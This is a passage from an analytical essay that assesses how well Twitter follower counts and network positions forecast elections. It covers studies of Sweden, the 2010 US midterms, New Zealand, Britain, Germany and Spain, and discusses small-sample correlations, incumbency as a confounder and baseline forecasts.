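The politicians' accounts were an incomplete and lopsided sample of Swedish politics. Larsson and Kalsnes, in *Of course we are on Facebook*, looked up the members of the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments in the first week of May 2013 and found that 58% of the Swedish members had Twitter accounts. A graph of members' accounts would therefore have left out about four in ten. The median Swedish member with an account sent 0.95 tweets a day, but the mean was 2.85 because a few members tweeted far more than the rest.

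Larsson and Kalsnes describe the most active politicians in the two countries as "underdogs", who were more likely to be young, in opposition and without a prominent post. This is a problem for forecasts that use activity on the platform to measure support. Two ministers, Annie Lööf and Birgitta Ohlsson, were among the heaviest users in Sweden, but most of the others were not ministers.

Candidates for the European Parliament were not much more enthusiastic about Twitter. Sandberg and Ohberg sent a survey to all 315 candidates of the main parties after the May election, and 46% answered. Of these, 65% used Twitter, and 38% of the users considered it important to their campaign. As a group, they ranked it sixth of 18 campaign activities, and Facebook third. Candidates who cared about online campaigning may have been more willing to answer, in which case the figures for all candidates would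 be lower.

Sweden Democrat candidates rated every campaign activity as less important than other candidates did, and were slightly more sceptical about social media. Journalists had gone through their accounts during the campaign, and some candidates had to resign over what the journalists found. A graph of politicians is likely to understate the strength of a party whose candidates have reasons to keep quiet online.

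Twitter users were also unusual. Larsson cites surveys in which 4 to 6% of Swedes used Twitter daily, and he describes the users as urban, highly educated and familiar with the media. The follower counts reflect their interests. The Pirate Party had the most followers, narrowly ahead of the Social Democrats, but won less than 1% of the vote a month later. Feminist Initiative had almost twice as many followers as the Sweden Democrats, but the Sweden Democrats won four times as many votes. Feminist Initiative also had by far the busiest party account, with 10,533 tweets between January 1 and September 17, followed by the Centre Party with 3,444.

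Pirate Party candidates were also among the most retweeted users under the 2010 election hashtag, along with some other politicians and journalists, according to *Social Media and Elections in Sweden since 2010*, Bruns's (2015) notes on a talk by Larsson. By 2014 the network had become more diverse and included more journalists and media organisations.

Follower counts for the official party accounts give a rough check on how much a Swedish correlation depends on which parties are included. For the eight parliamentary parties, the correlation between followers and the September vote is 0.75. Without the Social Democrats it is 0.50. Adding Feminist Initiative and the Pirates to the original eight lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.4, even if the Pirates are credited with every vote that went to a party outside the table. These figures do not reproduce the study's, which used SALSA scores for politicians,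 but they show that in a country with so few parties, the choice of parties can decide whether a correlation looks strong or weak.

### "Strong" and "relatively poor"

The square of a correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set can account for. The correlation between the politicians' positions and the vote shares was 0.79 for the European election in May and 0.65 for the national election in September, so the positions accounted for 62% of the variation in vote shares in May and 42% in September.

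Social scientists often call any correlation above 0.5 large, because they usually compare it with zero and most of what they study has many causes. By that standard, Dokoohaki and colleagues were right to call their correlations of 0.65 and 0.79 strong. The correlations would have been a discovery if the researchers had expected the Twitter graph to be unrelated to votes.

Phillips and colleagues reviewed forecasts and concluded that social media can predict elections, but less accurately than traditional polls. One method that analysed the text of tweets predicted the French legislative elections of 2012 with a mean absolute error of 2.38 points, compared with an average error of 1.23 points for polls. Forecasts have to be judged against other ways of predicting the same result, and by that standard a method that leaves more than half the variation unexplained is poor.

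Their comparison is less exact than it looks, however. Of the 13 studies in their table on politics, seven report a mean absolute error and only three report a correlation. The Swedish study is the only one of those three that forecasts an election, as the other two are about public opinion. These numbers are not enough to rank it against the other forecasts, because an r of 0.65 cannot be converted into an error in percentage points without more information.

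An example in the same review shows why a high correlation can be of little use in forecasting. One study used the tone of tweets to predict the next month's value of a well-known American index of consumer confidence. The correlation was 0.78, almost the same as the Swedish figure for the European election. But the index's own earlier values gave a correlation of 0.80, and adding the tweets raised it only to 0.81.

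Such correlations can also be unstable. The same researchers had found a correlation of 0.73 between the tone of tweets about President Obama and his approval ratings, but others who repeated the method on slightly different dates got 0.22.

### What eight parties can show

With eight pairs of numbers, a correlation can be high by luck. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard way to calculate how far luck might have moved it. First, the correlation is converted to a new scale, on which its errors follow roughly the usual bell curve:

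z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs, which gives 0.447 for eight parties. For the national election, r = 0.65 gives z = 0.775. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.101 to 1.652. These limits convert back to correlations of −0.10 and 0.93.

The national result is therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The same calculation for the European election gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.96, which excludes zero but still ranges from a weak correlation to a nearly perfect one. With eight parties, a correlation must be at least 0.71 to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and only the European correlation meets that threshold.

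If the units were 100 independent politicians, the interval for the national election would be much narrower, from 0.52 to 0.75. But politicians from the same party are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

Fisher's method treats the eight parties as a sample from a larger population of similar parties, but they were all the parties in the Riksdag. It also assumes that both sets of numbers are roughly bell-shaped, and Swedish vote shares are not, because two parties are much larger than the other six. The intervals are therefore rough, but they still show that these two correlations are not enough to establish how closely network position follows votes in general.

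### The last election as a forecast

The obvious baseline for the national election is the previous one. The eight parties' vote shares in 2010 and 2014 correlate at r = 0.94 (r² = 0.89). Predicting that each party would repeat its 2010 share would have come much closer to the result than the Twitter graph did, with a mean absolute error of 2.2 points.

Like the study itself, this comparison is weak because it covers only eight parties. The Twitter graph did much worse than the baseline, but the gap could be partly luck, since the 95% interval for 0.94 runs from 0.71 to 0.99 and overlaps with the interval for 0.65.

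The 0.94 correlation is less impressive than it seems, because almost all of it comes from the gap between large and small parties. Scoring the Social Democrats and the Moderates 1 and the other six parties 0 also gives a correlation of 0.94 with the September result. Among the six smaller parties, the 2010 shares do not predict the 2014 shares (r = −0.21).

Any method that identifies the two largest parties will therefore get a high correlation in Sweden, even if its scores for the other parties are uninformative. A Twitter graph could easily identify them, since large parties tend to attract more links. Yet the study's correlation for the national election was only 0.65, which is surprisingly low. Either the scores did not clearly separate the two big parties from the rest, or they gave some smaller party far too high a score. The Left Party could well be such a party, since its official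 account had almost as many followers as the Moderates' account but its share of the vote was a quarter of theirs.

As a forecast for 2014, the 2010 result was off by 7.2 points for the Sweden Democrats, who more than doubled their share, and by 6.8 points for the Moderates, who lost almost a quarter of theirs. For each of the other six parties it was within 1.6 points. A network measure would have been valuable if it had picked up either large change, but the follower counts gave no warning of the Sweden Democrats' rise. In August they had the fewest Twitter followers of all ten parties. They had 85,250 fans on Facebook, more than any other parliamentary party, so the failure may have been specific to Twitter.

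The baseline, the 2010 national vote shares, is weaker for the European election. It correlates with the May 2014 shares at 0.77, against 0.79 for the Twitter graph. With only eight parties, a difference of 0.02 is too small to matter, so the two were about equally good. Simply separating the two big parties from the other six gives a correlation of 0.74.

The 2009 European election result would probably have been a better baseline than the 2010 national result. According to a fact sheet from the University of Gothenburg (Göteborgs universitet, 2025), parties that are large in national elections generally do worse in European ones, and the 2009 result already reflected that tendency. Dokoohaki and colleagues' figure for the European election is at best slightly better than the 2010 baseline, which a careful forecaster would have improved on.

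The graph could still have contained information that the last election did not. The Greens jumped from 7.3% in 2010 to 15.4% in May 2014, and a network that placed Green politicians near the top would have helped forecast that rise. To test this, a researcher would have to predict each party's change since the last election, or check whether adding the scores to the old result improves the forecast, as the researchers did with consumer confidence. A correlation between scores and votes can't answer the question, because it mostly measures which parties are big.

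### What a correlation hides

A forecast can correlate more strongly with the result than another forecast that is closer to it. As an invented example, two forecasters predict an election with eight parties and a 4% threshold.

| Party | Result (%) | Forecast 1 (%) | Forecast 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 24 | 17 | 26 |
| C | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| E | 8 | 11 | 10 |
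| F | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| G | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| H | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| **Correlation with the result** | | **0.99** | **0.95** |
| **MAE (points)** | | **4.75** | **2.5** |

Forecast 1 has the higher correlation but almost twice the error. It is 11 points too low for the largest party and puts party H comfortably above the threshold for parliament, which the party missed. The forecast compresses the parties' shares towards the middle in a regular way, so a linear rescaling could spread them out again, but the forecaster would need to know in advance how much to rescale.

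Follower counts are compressed in this way. The Social Democrats had three times as many followers as the Sweden Democrats, who had the fewest of any Riksdag party, while the largest vote share in September was almost seven times the smallest. Predicting vote shares from the eight parties' follower counts gives an MAE of 6.0 points for the national election, despite the correlation of 0.75. Using each party's previous result as the prediction would have given little more than a third of that error.

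It is possible to work out the smallest error that any correlation allows. Suppose a forecaster converts her scores into vote shares with the best possible straight line, which she could only know after the election. The line leaves a proportion 1 − r² of the variation unexplained. Her root mean square error (RMSE), which is similar to the MAE but gives more weight to large misses, is then:

RMSE = (standard deviation of the vote shares) × √(1 − r²)

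The standard deviation of the eight parties' vote shares was 5.8 points in May and 9.3 points in September. Predicting the same share for every party would give an RMSE equal to this standard deviation. The table below applies the formula to the study's correlations and the alternatives.

| Forecast based on | r, European | Smallest RMSE, European (points) | r, national | Smallest RMSE, national (points) |
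|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same share for every party | none | 5.8 | none | 9.3 |
| Politicians' network scores (the Swedish study) | 0.79 | 3.6 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| Followers of party accounts, August 2014 | 0.63 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 6.1 |
| Two large parties against six small ones | 0.74 | 3.9 | 0.94 | 3.1 |
| National result of 2010 | 0.77 | 3.7 | 0.94 | 3.1 |

If the study compared these eight parties, no conversion of its scores into vote shares could have predicted the national result with an RMSE below 7.0 points. That is only about a quarter lower than the error from predicting the same share for every party. Errors of this size would make the forecast useless for the six parties that won less than 13%, and it could not have shown which parties were at risk of missing the threshold. For the European election, the smallest possible error is 3.6 points, which is respectable but larger than the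 errors of good polls.

Real forecasts would do worse than the table suggests, because nobody knows the best-fitting line before the election. The previous election's results also have an advantage because they are already vote shares and need no conversion. Without any adjustment, the 2010 result had an RMSE of 3.6 points for the 2014 national election. Its RMSE for the European election was 7.1 points, higher mostly because the Moderates won 13.7%, compared with 30.1% in 2010.

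### Why was the European correlation higher?

The graph matched the European election better than the national one, even though the national election attracted more interest and more voters. The evidence for several possible explanations is mixed.

One possible explanation is that individual politicians matter more in European elections. Berg and Oscarsson compared the two elections of 2014 using surveys that followed the same voters from May to September. They found that four in ten people who voted in May chose a different party in September, and that voters' opinions of the leading candidates had a large effect on the European result. They consider this reasonable because Sweden elects only 20 members of the European Parliament, compared with 349 of the Riksdag, and each of the 20 has to be effective among 751 members. On election night, The Local (2014) reported a poll by the broadcaster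 SVT in which 52% of voters said they had marked a named candidate. If Swedes were voting partly for people, a score built from politicians' accounts might well match the result better. This is plausible, but it also requires that the politicians who attracted links on Twitter were the ones who won votes in May.

Berg and Oscarsson's other main explanation for the different results is that the two campaigns were about different issues. Liljeqvist (2014) wrote after the European election that voters had rewarded parties with a specific cause (green politics, feminism or nationalism). Feminist Initiative sent the most tweets of any party and the Greens were the most active on Facebook, so an election in which such parties do well should suit a forecast based on social media. The Sweden Democrats are an exception, because they also did well in May but had few Twitter followers.

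The follower counts do not support this explanation either. They correlate more strongly with the national result (0.75) than with the European result (0.63), the reverse of the order in the study. Larsson counted the followers in August, closer to the national election, which may have raised the correlation with that result. But follower numbers usually change slowly, and the gap between the two correlations comes mostly from differences in the votes. The Greens, with an average number of followers, fell from second-largest party in May to fourth-largest in September, while the Moderates, with many followers, gained almost 10 points.

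Turnout, which was 51% in May and 86% in September, might also have played a part. People who follow politicians on Twitter are probably more interested in politics than average, and such people are more likely to vote in an election that others ignore. Feminist Initiative's results seem to fit this. It won 204,005 votes in May and 194,719 in September, but its share fell from 5.5% to 3.1% because 2.5 million more people cast valid votes. However, these totals may hide many voters who switched to or from the party. Berg and Oscarsson tested turnout as an explanation for the difference between the two results and found that it mattered much less than issues and candidates.

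Finally, the gap between the study's two correlations may be due to chance. On Fisher's scale, the correlations differ by 0.30, and the standard error of the difference between two independent correlations with eight pairs each is 0.63. A gap at least this large would appear by chance more often than not. This calculation is only approximate because the two elections were not independent. The same parties stood in both, and their shares in May and September correlate at 0.83. This overlap also makes the two correlations weaker evidence than two separate successes would be, because a score that matched one result was likely to match the other fairly well.

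## Do better-connected candidates win more often?

A Swedish election gives a forecaster only about eight results to check, one for each party. Countries that elect politicians one district at a time provide hundreds, so a test there depends much less on luck. Simple figures from such contests can look impressive. In *Popularity Contest*, Schlesinger (2010) reported for ABC News that the candidate with more Twitter followers had won 74% of Senate races in the November 2010 US midterms, and the candidate with more Facebook "likes" had won 71%.

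Those figures are better than a coin toss, but the baseline is predicting that the incumbent will win. *Social Media and Electoral Dynamics* (Yildirim, Petrova and Sen, 2020) notes that in some years well over 90% of American incumbents who seek re-election succeed.

### Office as a confounder

Holding office is a confounder, a third factor that affects both a candidate's Twitter following and her votes. A sitting member has staff to run her account, regular press coverage and years to collect followers. Voters also recognise her name, and her district usually already favours her party. She will therefore tend to have more followers and more votes than her challenger, even if having more followers doesn't win her any votes.

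Suppose 100 districts each have a sitting member and one challenger, and the sitting member has more followers in 95 of them. Suppose also that followers make no difference, so sitting members win 90% of the time whether or not they have more followers than the challenger. The candidate with more followers would still win 86 races on average, 85.5 as the sitting member (90% of 95) and 0.5 as the challenger (10% of 5). Picking the candidate with more followers would therefore be right 86% of the time, while always picking the sitting member, without looking at Twitter, would be right 90% of the time.

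To find out whether follower counts help predict election results independently of other factors, researchers have to compare candidates in similar positions. They could check, for example, whether incumbents lose more often when their challengers have more followers. When there are several confounders, researchers usually fit a regression, an equation that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the result while holding the others, called controls, constant.

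A forecaster only needs to know whether follower counts improve a prediction that already uses office and party, not why they do. A campaign manager wants to know whether gaining followers would win votes, which is much harder to establish.

### The follow graph of the 2010 midterms

Livne, Simmons and colleagues (2011) ran the most direct test of network position in *The Party Is Over Here*. They searched for the Twitter accounts of 2010 candidates for the House, the Senate and state governorships, and removed the fake ones. The remaining 687 accounts covered about half of all candidates. They belonged to 339 Democrats and 348 Republicans, and 95 of the Republicans were members of the Tea Party, a conservative grassroots movement.

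The researchers collected all 4,429 follow links between these accounts in the hours before voting began. The graph contains no voters, so a candidate's in-degree is the number of other candidates who follow her.

Republican candidates were much better connected to each other than Democratic candidates were. Livne and colleagues measured this by density, the number of links in a group divided by the number possible. Density was 0.007 among the 339 Democrats (roughly 800 links) and 0.032 among the 253 Republicans outside the Tea Party (roughly 2,000 links). The average Democrat had 2.6 followers among their own party's candidates, and the average Republican, counting the Tea Party, had 9.

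The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates a candidate's probability of winning from their characteristics. They split the sample into ten parts and predicted the results in each part using an equation fitted to the other nine.

Besides in-degree, PageRank and the HITS authority score, they tested closeness, which is higher when fewer steps separate a candidate from the others. It is the number of accounts she can reach divided by the sum of the steps to each one. If she can reach 100 accounts in a total of 250 steps, her closeness is 0.4. They calculated it separately for incoming links, outgoing links and all links regardless of direction. The table shows how well some of the measures did on their own.

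| Measure used alone | Candidates classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether the candidate's party already held the seat | 78.9 |
| Whether the candidate was the incumbent | 76.9 |
| In-degree | 74.6 |
| Closeness, all links | 73.5 |
| PageRank | 66.4 |
| Closeness, incoming links | 64.7 |
| HITS authority | 63.8 |
| Whether the candidate was a Republican | 61.0 |
| Number of tweets | 57.8 |
| Out-degree (number of candidates she follows) | 57.5 |

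A forecaster who predicted the more common outcome for everyone would probably get scores close to those at the bottom of the table. In-degree did far better, and almost as well as incumbency. Each additional candidate who followed a politician was associated with about 29% higher odds of that politician winning.

PageRank and HITS, which are more complex measures, did worse than a simple count of followers. Closeness may have scored poorly for incoming links because it can overrate candidates with few followers. If a candidate's only follower is someone nobody follows, that account is the only one that can reach her, and it is one step away. Her closeness is therefore 1, the highest possible value.

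In-degree could have done well because politicians follow colleagues who hold office. The combined equations test this. With only incumbency, party and whether the party already held the seat, the equation classified 81.5% of candidates correctly. Adding closeness raised this to 84.0%, or about 17 more candidates out of 687. Adding the number of tweets and a measure of how closely a candidate's language resembled everyone else's, instead of closeness, gave 83.8%. With everything included, accuracy reached 88.0%. The follow graph therefore added 2.5 points to the equation with only office and party, and 4.2 points to the one that also included the tweet measures.

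These gains are real but modest, and a forecaster in 2010 would probably have got less out of the graph. The equations were fitted to nine-tenths of the results and tested on the remaining tenth, so they could benefit from 2010 being a good year for Republicans, who were also better connected. A forecaster would not have had those results before polling day, and an equation fitted to 2008, a good year for Democrats, could have been quite different. Chance is also a concern, since the standard error of an accuracy of 84% with 687 candidates is 1.4 points, although comparing two equations on the same candidates is more precise than that suggests.

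Livne and colleagues also predicted the winners of the 63 races for which they had enough data, picking the candidate with the higher probability of winning under the full model. They were right in 49 races, or 78%. Predicting that each seat would stay with the party that held it was right for 78.9% of candidates in the whole sample. The 63 races may have been closer than average, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the Twitter data helped to pick winners.

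### New Zealand, 2011

Cameron, Barrett and Stewardson (2013), in *Can Social Media Predict Election Results?*, noticed that the American model lost only about seven points of accuracy without its Twitter variables, and suspected that most of its accuracy came from office and party. Their own study covers the candidate vote in the New Zealand general election of November 26, 2011, in which people cast one vote for a party and another for a candidate in their local electorate.

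Of the 453 candidates, 59% were on Facebook and 28% were on Twitter. The researchers could count Facebook friends on election day for 161 candidates and Twitter followers for 98. These counts include anyone on the platform, whereas the American graph included only other candidates. The researchers controlled for incumbency, whether the candidate's party had won the electorate in 2008, her place on the party's national list, and her party.

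The researchers fitted one set of regressions to vote shares and another to whether the candidate won.

| | Friends or followers alone | Controls alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: variation in vote share explained (%) | 13.6 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Facebook: winners predicted correctly (%) | 16.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| Twitter: variation in vote share explained (%) | 6.2 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| Twitter: winners predicted correctly (%) | 5.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

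The table resolves a discrepancy in the review by Phillips and colleagues. They write that network size alone identified 16.7% of winners, controls alone 88.1% and both together 90.5%, but their summary table lists the same study's accuracy as 94.6%. The first three figures are for Facebook, and the 94.6% is for Twitter, where the controls reached that accuracy without follower counts.

The percentages are also less precise than they look, because they come from few people. The Facebook percentages match 7, 37 and 38 winners out of 42, so adding friend counts identified one more winner. The Twitter percentages match 2 and 35 winners out of 37. The 5.4% covers only the winners, so it doesn't show that the equation did worse than guessing. Most candidates lose, so an equation that uses only follower counts rarely gives anyone a better than even chance of winning, and it misses nearly all the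 winners.

Numbers of Facebook friends and Twitter followers had a statistically significant relationship with vote share, but follower numbers had no significant relationship with winning. Without controls, a thousand extra Twitter followers went with 1.6 more points of the vote, and a thousand extra Facebook friends with 7.1 more. With the controls, these figures fell to 0.6 and 1.4 points. In the Twitter sample, standing for the party that already held the electorate went with about 23 more points, the same as some 38,000 extra followers at 0.6 points per thousand.

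Replacing total followers with followers gained in the last week, which might be a better sign of a late swing, raised the variation explained only from 90.4% to 90.8%. Each thousand followers gained that week went with 4.2 points, seven times as much as each thousand followers in total.

Cameron and colleagues conclude that social media will make a difference only in closely contested elections. This does not follow from their results, which show a correlation, not an effect. It also does not help a forecaster, because their typical error in predicting a candidate's vote share was 5.2 points with the controls and 5.0 points after adding followers, both too large to call a close race.

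Vepsäläinen, Li and Suomi (2024) also found that, on both Facebook and Twitter, candidates with more followers tended to do better in elections. The strength of this relationship depended on the candidates' political experience, which fits the idea that follower counts mean different things for newcomers and established politicians.

### Who gets followers?

Follower counts would be a good guide to votes if people mostly followed the candidates they supported. In *What Drives Politicians' Online Popularity?*, Vaccari and Nielsen (2013) tested what explained the size of candidates' audiences on websites, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the 112 most competitive House districts of 2010. Candidates who featured more on political blogs had larger audiences, as did challengers and candidates for open seats. Standing in the polls, campaign spending and news coverage had no significant effect.

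The result for polls is the most damaging for forecasters, since a measure of support should rise with support. It needs some caution, however, because both candidates in a competitive district are usually close to half the vote, which leaves little difference in the polls for followers to reflect. The sample also leaves out safe seats, where the gap in support is greatest.

The confounding in the result for challengers runs in the opposite direction from the example above, and the result comes from one year and one set of districts. According to the notes to *What Drives Politicians' Online Popularity?*, 133 of the 224 candidates were not incumbents, including 99 of the 112 Republicans, which leaves 78 Democratic incumbents and 13 Republican ones. Most of the challengers were therefore Republicans, in a year when Republicans gained seats. A forecaster who backed the candidate with the larger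 audience would often have picked a Republican challenger and been right, but for reasons that might not apply two years later.

Nielsen and Vaccari (2013), in *Do People "Like" Politicians on Facebook?*, found that the median candidate on Twitter in the same districts, which had about 700,000 inhabitants each, had 365 followers. Fewer than one candidate in twenty had more than 3,500. They also found that attention was distributed more unequally than income in the United States, and that even outstanding popularity online did not guarantee victory. Michele Bachmann, a Republican from Minnesota, had 139,203 supporters on Facebook and won. Alan Grayson, a Democrat from Florida, had 30,807, more than any other Democrat in the sample, and lost his seat.

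At the other extreme, Earl Pomeroy, a long-serving Democratic congressman from North Dakota, had six Twitter followers on the night he lost, as Nielsen (2010) noted in *Twitter in the Midterms*. When follower counts are this low, a handful of journalists or keen volunteers could put either candidate ahead.

Comparing candidates across different kinds of races adds another distortion. *Equalization or normalization?*, a study of 302 candidates in the same midterms, found that prominent candidates in bigger races had more followers, and that those with more followers received more mentions and retweets. A Senate candidate in a large state will have more followers and more votes than a House candidate simply because the state has more people than a House district. Researchers can avoid this by using vote shares instead of totals, or by comparing only candidates who face each other.

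### Does campaigning on Twitter win votes?

It is hard to identify causes by comparing candidates in one election, because good campaigns do many things well at once. The day after the British general election of May 2015, Bright (2015), in *Could social media forecast political movements?*, compared the results with how often people had mentioned each candidate on Twitter. Adding up the mentions in each constituency gave a highly inaccurate picture of the results. In 50 constituencies he also compared mentions with each candidate's gain since the previous election. Green candidates with more mentions tended, roughly, to gain more, but there was little relationship for candidates of the anti-EU party UKIP. Labour lost the election despite putting clearly more effort into Twitter.

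Britain voted again two years later, and many of the same people stood. *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (Bright, Hale and colleagues, 2017) compares the same candidates across both elections. Its data covers seven parties in 631 constituencies, with almost 6,000 candidacies in total, and counts each candidate's tweets in the 24 days before the vote.

In the simplest comparison, candidates with a Twitter account won 8.7 points more than candidates without one in 2015, and 13.4 points more in 2017. After the researchers controlled for party, incumbency and campaign spending, the advantage shrank to 1.8 points in 2015 and 1.1 in 2017. Incumbency was associated with an advantage of 23 to 25 points. Among candidates with accounts, sending ten times as many tweets was associated with about one extra point in each election.

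Controls only remove what a researcher can measure. A charming candidate with devoted volunteers may tweet more and win more votes, and no official record shows her charm. Bright and colleagues dealt with this by looking at changes. In simplified form, their equation for candidate i in election t is:

vote share(i, t) = a(i) + b × log₁₀ tweets(i, t) + c × controls(i, t) + error(i, t)

The term a(i) stands for everything about the candidate that stays the same, including her charm and whether she stands in a safe seat. Subtracting the 2015 equation from the 2017 one removes it:

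change in vote share = b × change in log₁₀ tweets + c × change in controls + change in error

For the 818 candidates who stood in both elections and had accounts, the researchers estimated b at 0.57. A candidate who sent 50 tweets in 2015 and 500 in 2017 therefore did a little over half a point better than expected from her party's fortunes and the other controls. That is about 270 votes in a constituency where 48,000 people vote. It could decide a very close contest, and 4% of the contests in the data had a margin below one point.

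Bright and colleagues call this strong evidence that Twitter use makes a difference. Their design is much better than a comparison within one election, but it does not rule out the effects of other things that changed between the two elections. If a party decided in 2017 to target a seat, it might send volunteers, print more leaflets and help run the candidate's account. The candidate's tweets and votes would then both rise, even if the tweets had no effect. A candidate who sensed that she was about to win might also tweet more. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe other platforms and that only a field experiment could fully solve the remaining problems. The 818 candidates were also more successful than average, since about half of those who returned had won their seats in 2015.

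The study measured how much candidates tweeted rather than their position in a network, but it includes one test involving followers. If tweets win votes by reaching voters directly, each tweet should win more votes for candidates with more followers. The researchers found no sign of this in 2015, in 2017 or in the changes between those years. Replying to people did not help more than other kinds of tweet either.

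They suggest that Twitter works indirectly, through journalists and activists who pass on what candidates write. That is possible, but the same findings would appear if tweets had almost no effect and their number reflected the campaign's overall effort. Neither explanation gives a forecaster much reason to count followers. The candidates' audiences were also not very local. Just over 30% of the mentions with location data came from the candidate's own constituency, though only a small and unrepresentative group of users provides that data.

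Twitter may also help candidates win votes by helping them raise money. Yildirim and two colleagues found that inexperienced American politicians who joined Twitter raised at least 2 to 3% more in donations, while established politicians saw no such gain, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication. This is better evidence that Twitter has an effect than a correlation with votes would be, but the effect is small. If the British spending figures applied to these candidates, 3% more money would be associated with an increase of less than 0.05 percentage points in vote share.

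Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether Twitter helps candidates at all. Bright and colleagues list research on Dutch, American and European Parliament elections that found a positive relationship between Twitter use or online influence and results. They also cite Vaccari and Nielsen, who found that vote share correlated with popularity on Facebook but not on Twitter, and a study of the 2011 Scottish election that found little evidence of an effect. Each of these studies covered a single election, so none could separate the effect of Twitter from that of campaign quality, as the British comparison tried to do.

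### How much does position add?

None of these studies measures exactly what a candidate's position in the Twitter network adds to a forecast that already accounts for office, party and spending. The American and New Zealand equations include office and party but not spending. The British equations include all three, but they estimate the effect of tweets and use followers only as a possible influence on that effect.

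Leaving out money probably makes a candidate's position in the graph look more useful than it is, at least where money, followers and votes are correlated, as they were in Britain. The American gain of 2.5 points over office and party is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. In New Zealand, there was no gain in picking winners from Twitter and a gain of 0.8 points in explaining vote shares. A forecaster who already has these basic facts should expect little from a candidate's position, and a local poll could probably replace even that.

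The Twitter graph could improve forecasts most where incumbency and party don't distinguish the candidates, as in a party's primary for an open seat, where polls are also often scarce. Recent American primaries are discouraging, though. Deja Foxx, a political influencer with 795,000 followers across social media, sought the Democratic nomination for a U.S. House seat in Arizona in 2025. She won 22% of the vote, while Adelita Grijalva, a member of the county's governing board, won 61%. Wake Up To Politics' *You Can't Influence Your Way to Congress* describes several similar races between an online celebrity and a local official with political experience.

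A newsletter that collects examples of influencers who ran and lost cannot show how often candidates with large followings lose, because such a collection wouldn't include the primaries that the candidate with more followers won. Researchers could now count both outcomes for 2024, because the *Candidata* archive contains the social media accounts of candidates in the primaries and general elections for federal office.

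## Do better-connected parties win more votes?

Where people vote for parties, a forecaster has few results to check. Studies compare between four and fifteen parties at a time, so a single unusual party can weaken a correlation or reverse its sign, as in Sweden. But the studies cover countries with very different party systems and levels of internet access, and a relationship that holds in general should appear in most of them.

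### Counting a party's links

Parties with more Twitter accounts and more links did not win more votes in Germany's federal election of September 22, 2013. Lietz, Bleier, Wagner and colleagues (*When Politicians Talk*, 2014) collected the follow, retweet and mention links among 1,031 accounts, almost all belonging to leading candidates in that election. They were studying how parties converse rather than forecasting the election, but they list each party's result beside its network statistics. The last column of the table gives each party's share of all follow links, calculated from its number of politicians multiplied by their average in-degree.

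| Party | Votes (%) | Politicians on Twitter | Density of follows within the party | Average in-degree | Share of follow links (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 41.5 | 158 | 0.15 | 38 | 13 |
| SPD | 25.7 | 143 | 0.18 | 41 | 13 |
| The Left | 8.6 | 97 | 0.23 | 32 | 7 |
| Greens | 8.4 | 178 | 0.21 | 51 | 20 |
| FDP | 4.8 | 143 | 0.17 | 35 | 11 |
| Pirate Party | 2.2 | 312 | 0.16 | 52 | 36 |

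If anything, the better-connected parties won fewer votes. Votes have a correlation of -0.31 with the number of accounts, -0.26 with average in-degree and -0.41 with density. A forecast based on each party's share of the follow links would have put the Pirates first with 36%, almost the same as their 34.8% of mentions in the German tweets of 2009. Its mean absolute error would have been 16.7 points, compared with 13.5 for a forecast that gave all six parties equal shares.

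The Pirates account for much of this. Without them, the correlation between votes and the number of accounts is 0.24, and between votes and in-degree it is about zero. Pirate politicians also got most of their links from each other. Counting only follows from other parties, a reasonable choice, lowers the Pirates' share of the links from 36% to roughly 7%. It also changes the correlation between a party's share of links and its votes from -0.35 to about 0.6. These figures are rough because they are estimated from published densities, which are rounded. With only six parties, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so even 0.6 is weak evidence. The forecast would also still put the Greens first and miss by almost 10 points on average.

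The graph also left out the chancellor, Angela Merkel, because she had no Twitter account for others to follow, retweet or mention. Politicians referred to her with the hashtag #merkel instead, while her Social Democratic opponent, Peer Steinbrück, received mentions from nearly every party after their television debate. Her party still beat his by almost 16 points.

This kind of forecast did much better in Spain's 2011 election. *Characterizing and modeling an electoral campaign in the context of Twitter* compares the vote shares of the eight parties that won at least 1% with their shares of the tweets that named a party. The correlation is 0.98 and the mean absolute error is 2.4 points. The conservative People's Party (PP) had 39.9% of the tweets and 44.6% of the votes, and the Socialists (PSOE) had 26.3% and 28.7%. The Socialists had won about 44% in 2008, so the tweets matched a collapse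 that a forecast based on the previous result would have missed. Only UPyD, a small centrist party, had a clear mismatch, with 11.8% of the tweets and 4.7% of the votes. Its official account had sent 1,852 messages, more than any other party's.

However, this was not really a forecast, because the tweets contained reactions to the result. They covered three weeks that included election day, and over 13,000 of those naming the two main parties were sent in the 90 minutes when the results were coming out. The researchers also compared how fast tweets about the two parties accumulated. During the leaders' debate two weeks earlier, tweets about the PP's candidate grew 1.53 times as fast as those about his rival, almost the same as the ratio of their votes (1.55). But the ratio for the two parties was 2.31 while people were voting and 1.41 while the results came in, so the accuracy depends on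 which hours are chosen.

Counting followers instead of mentions gave a poor picture of Spain's latest election, on November 29, 2026. The follower figures are for Instagram, so they are only an indirect guide to Twitter. According to MarketingNews' *29N y el marketing político* (2026), the populist right-wing party Vox had the most followers, 1.31 million. The Socialists had 330,106, and the PP was fifth with 296,288. EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026) gives the seats as 133 for the PP, 116 for the Socialists and 52 for Vox. Vox therefore had about eleven times as many followers per seat as the PP, which won. The left-wing party Podemos had slightly more followers than the Socialists, but Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026) reported that Irene Montero, one of its best-known politicians, failed to win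 a seat.

Vox grew from 33 seats to 52, but a forecaster could not tell from a single count whether its following was an early sign of that growth, because most of those followers may have arrived years earlier. To predict change from followers, a forecaster would need to know how many each party had gained since the last election.

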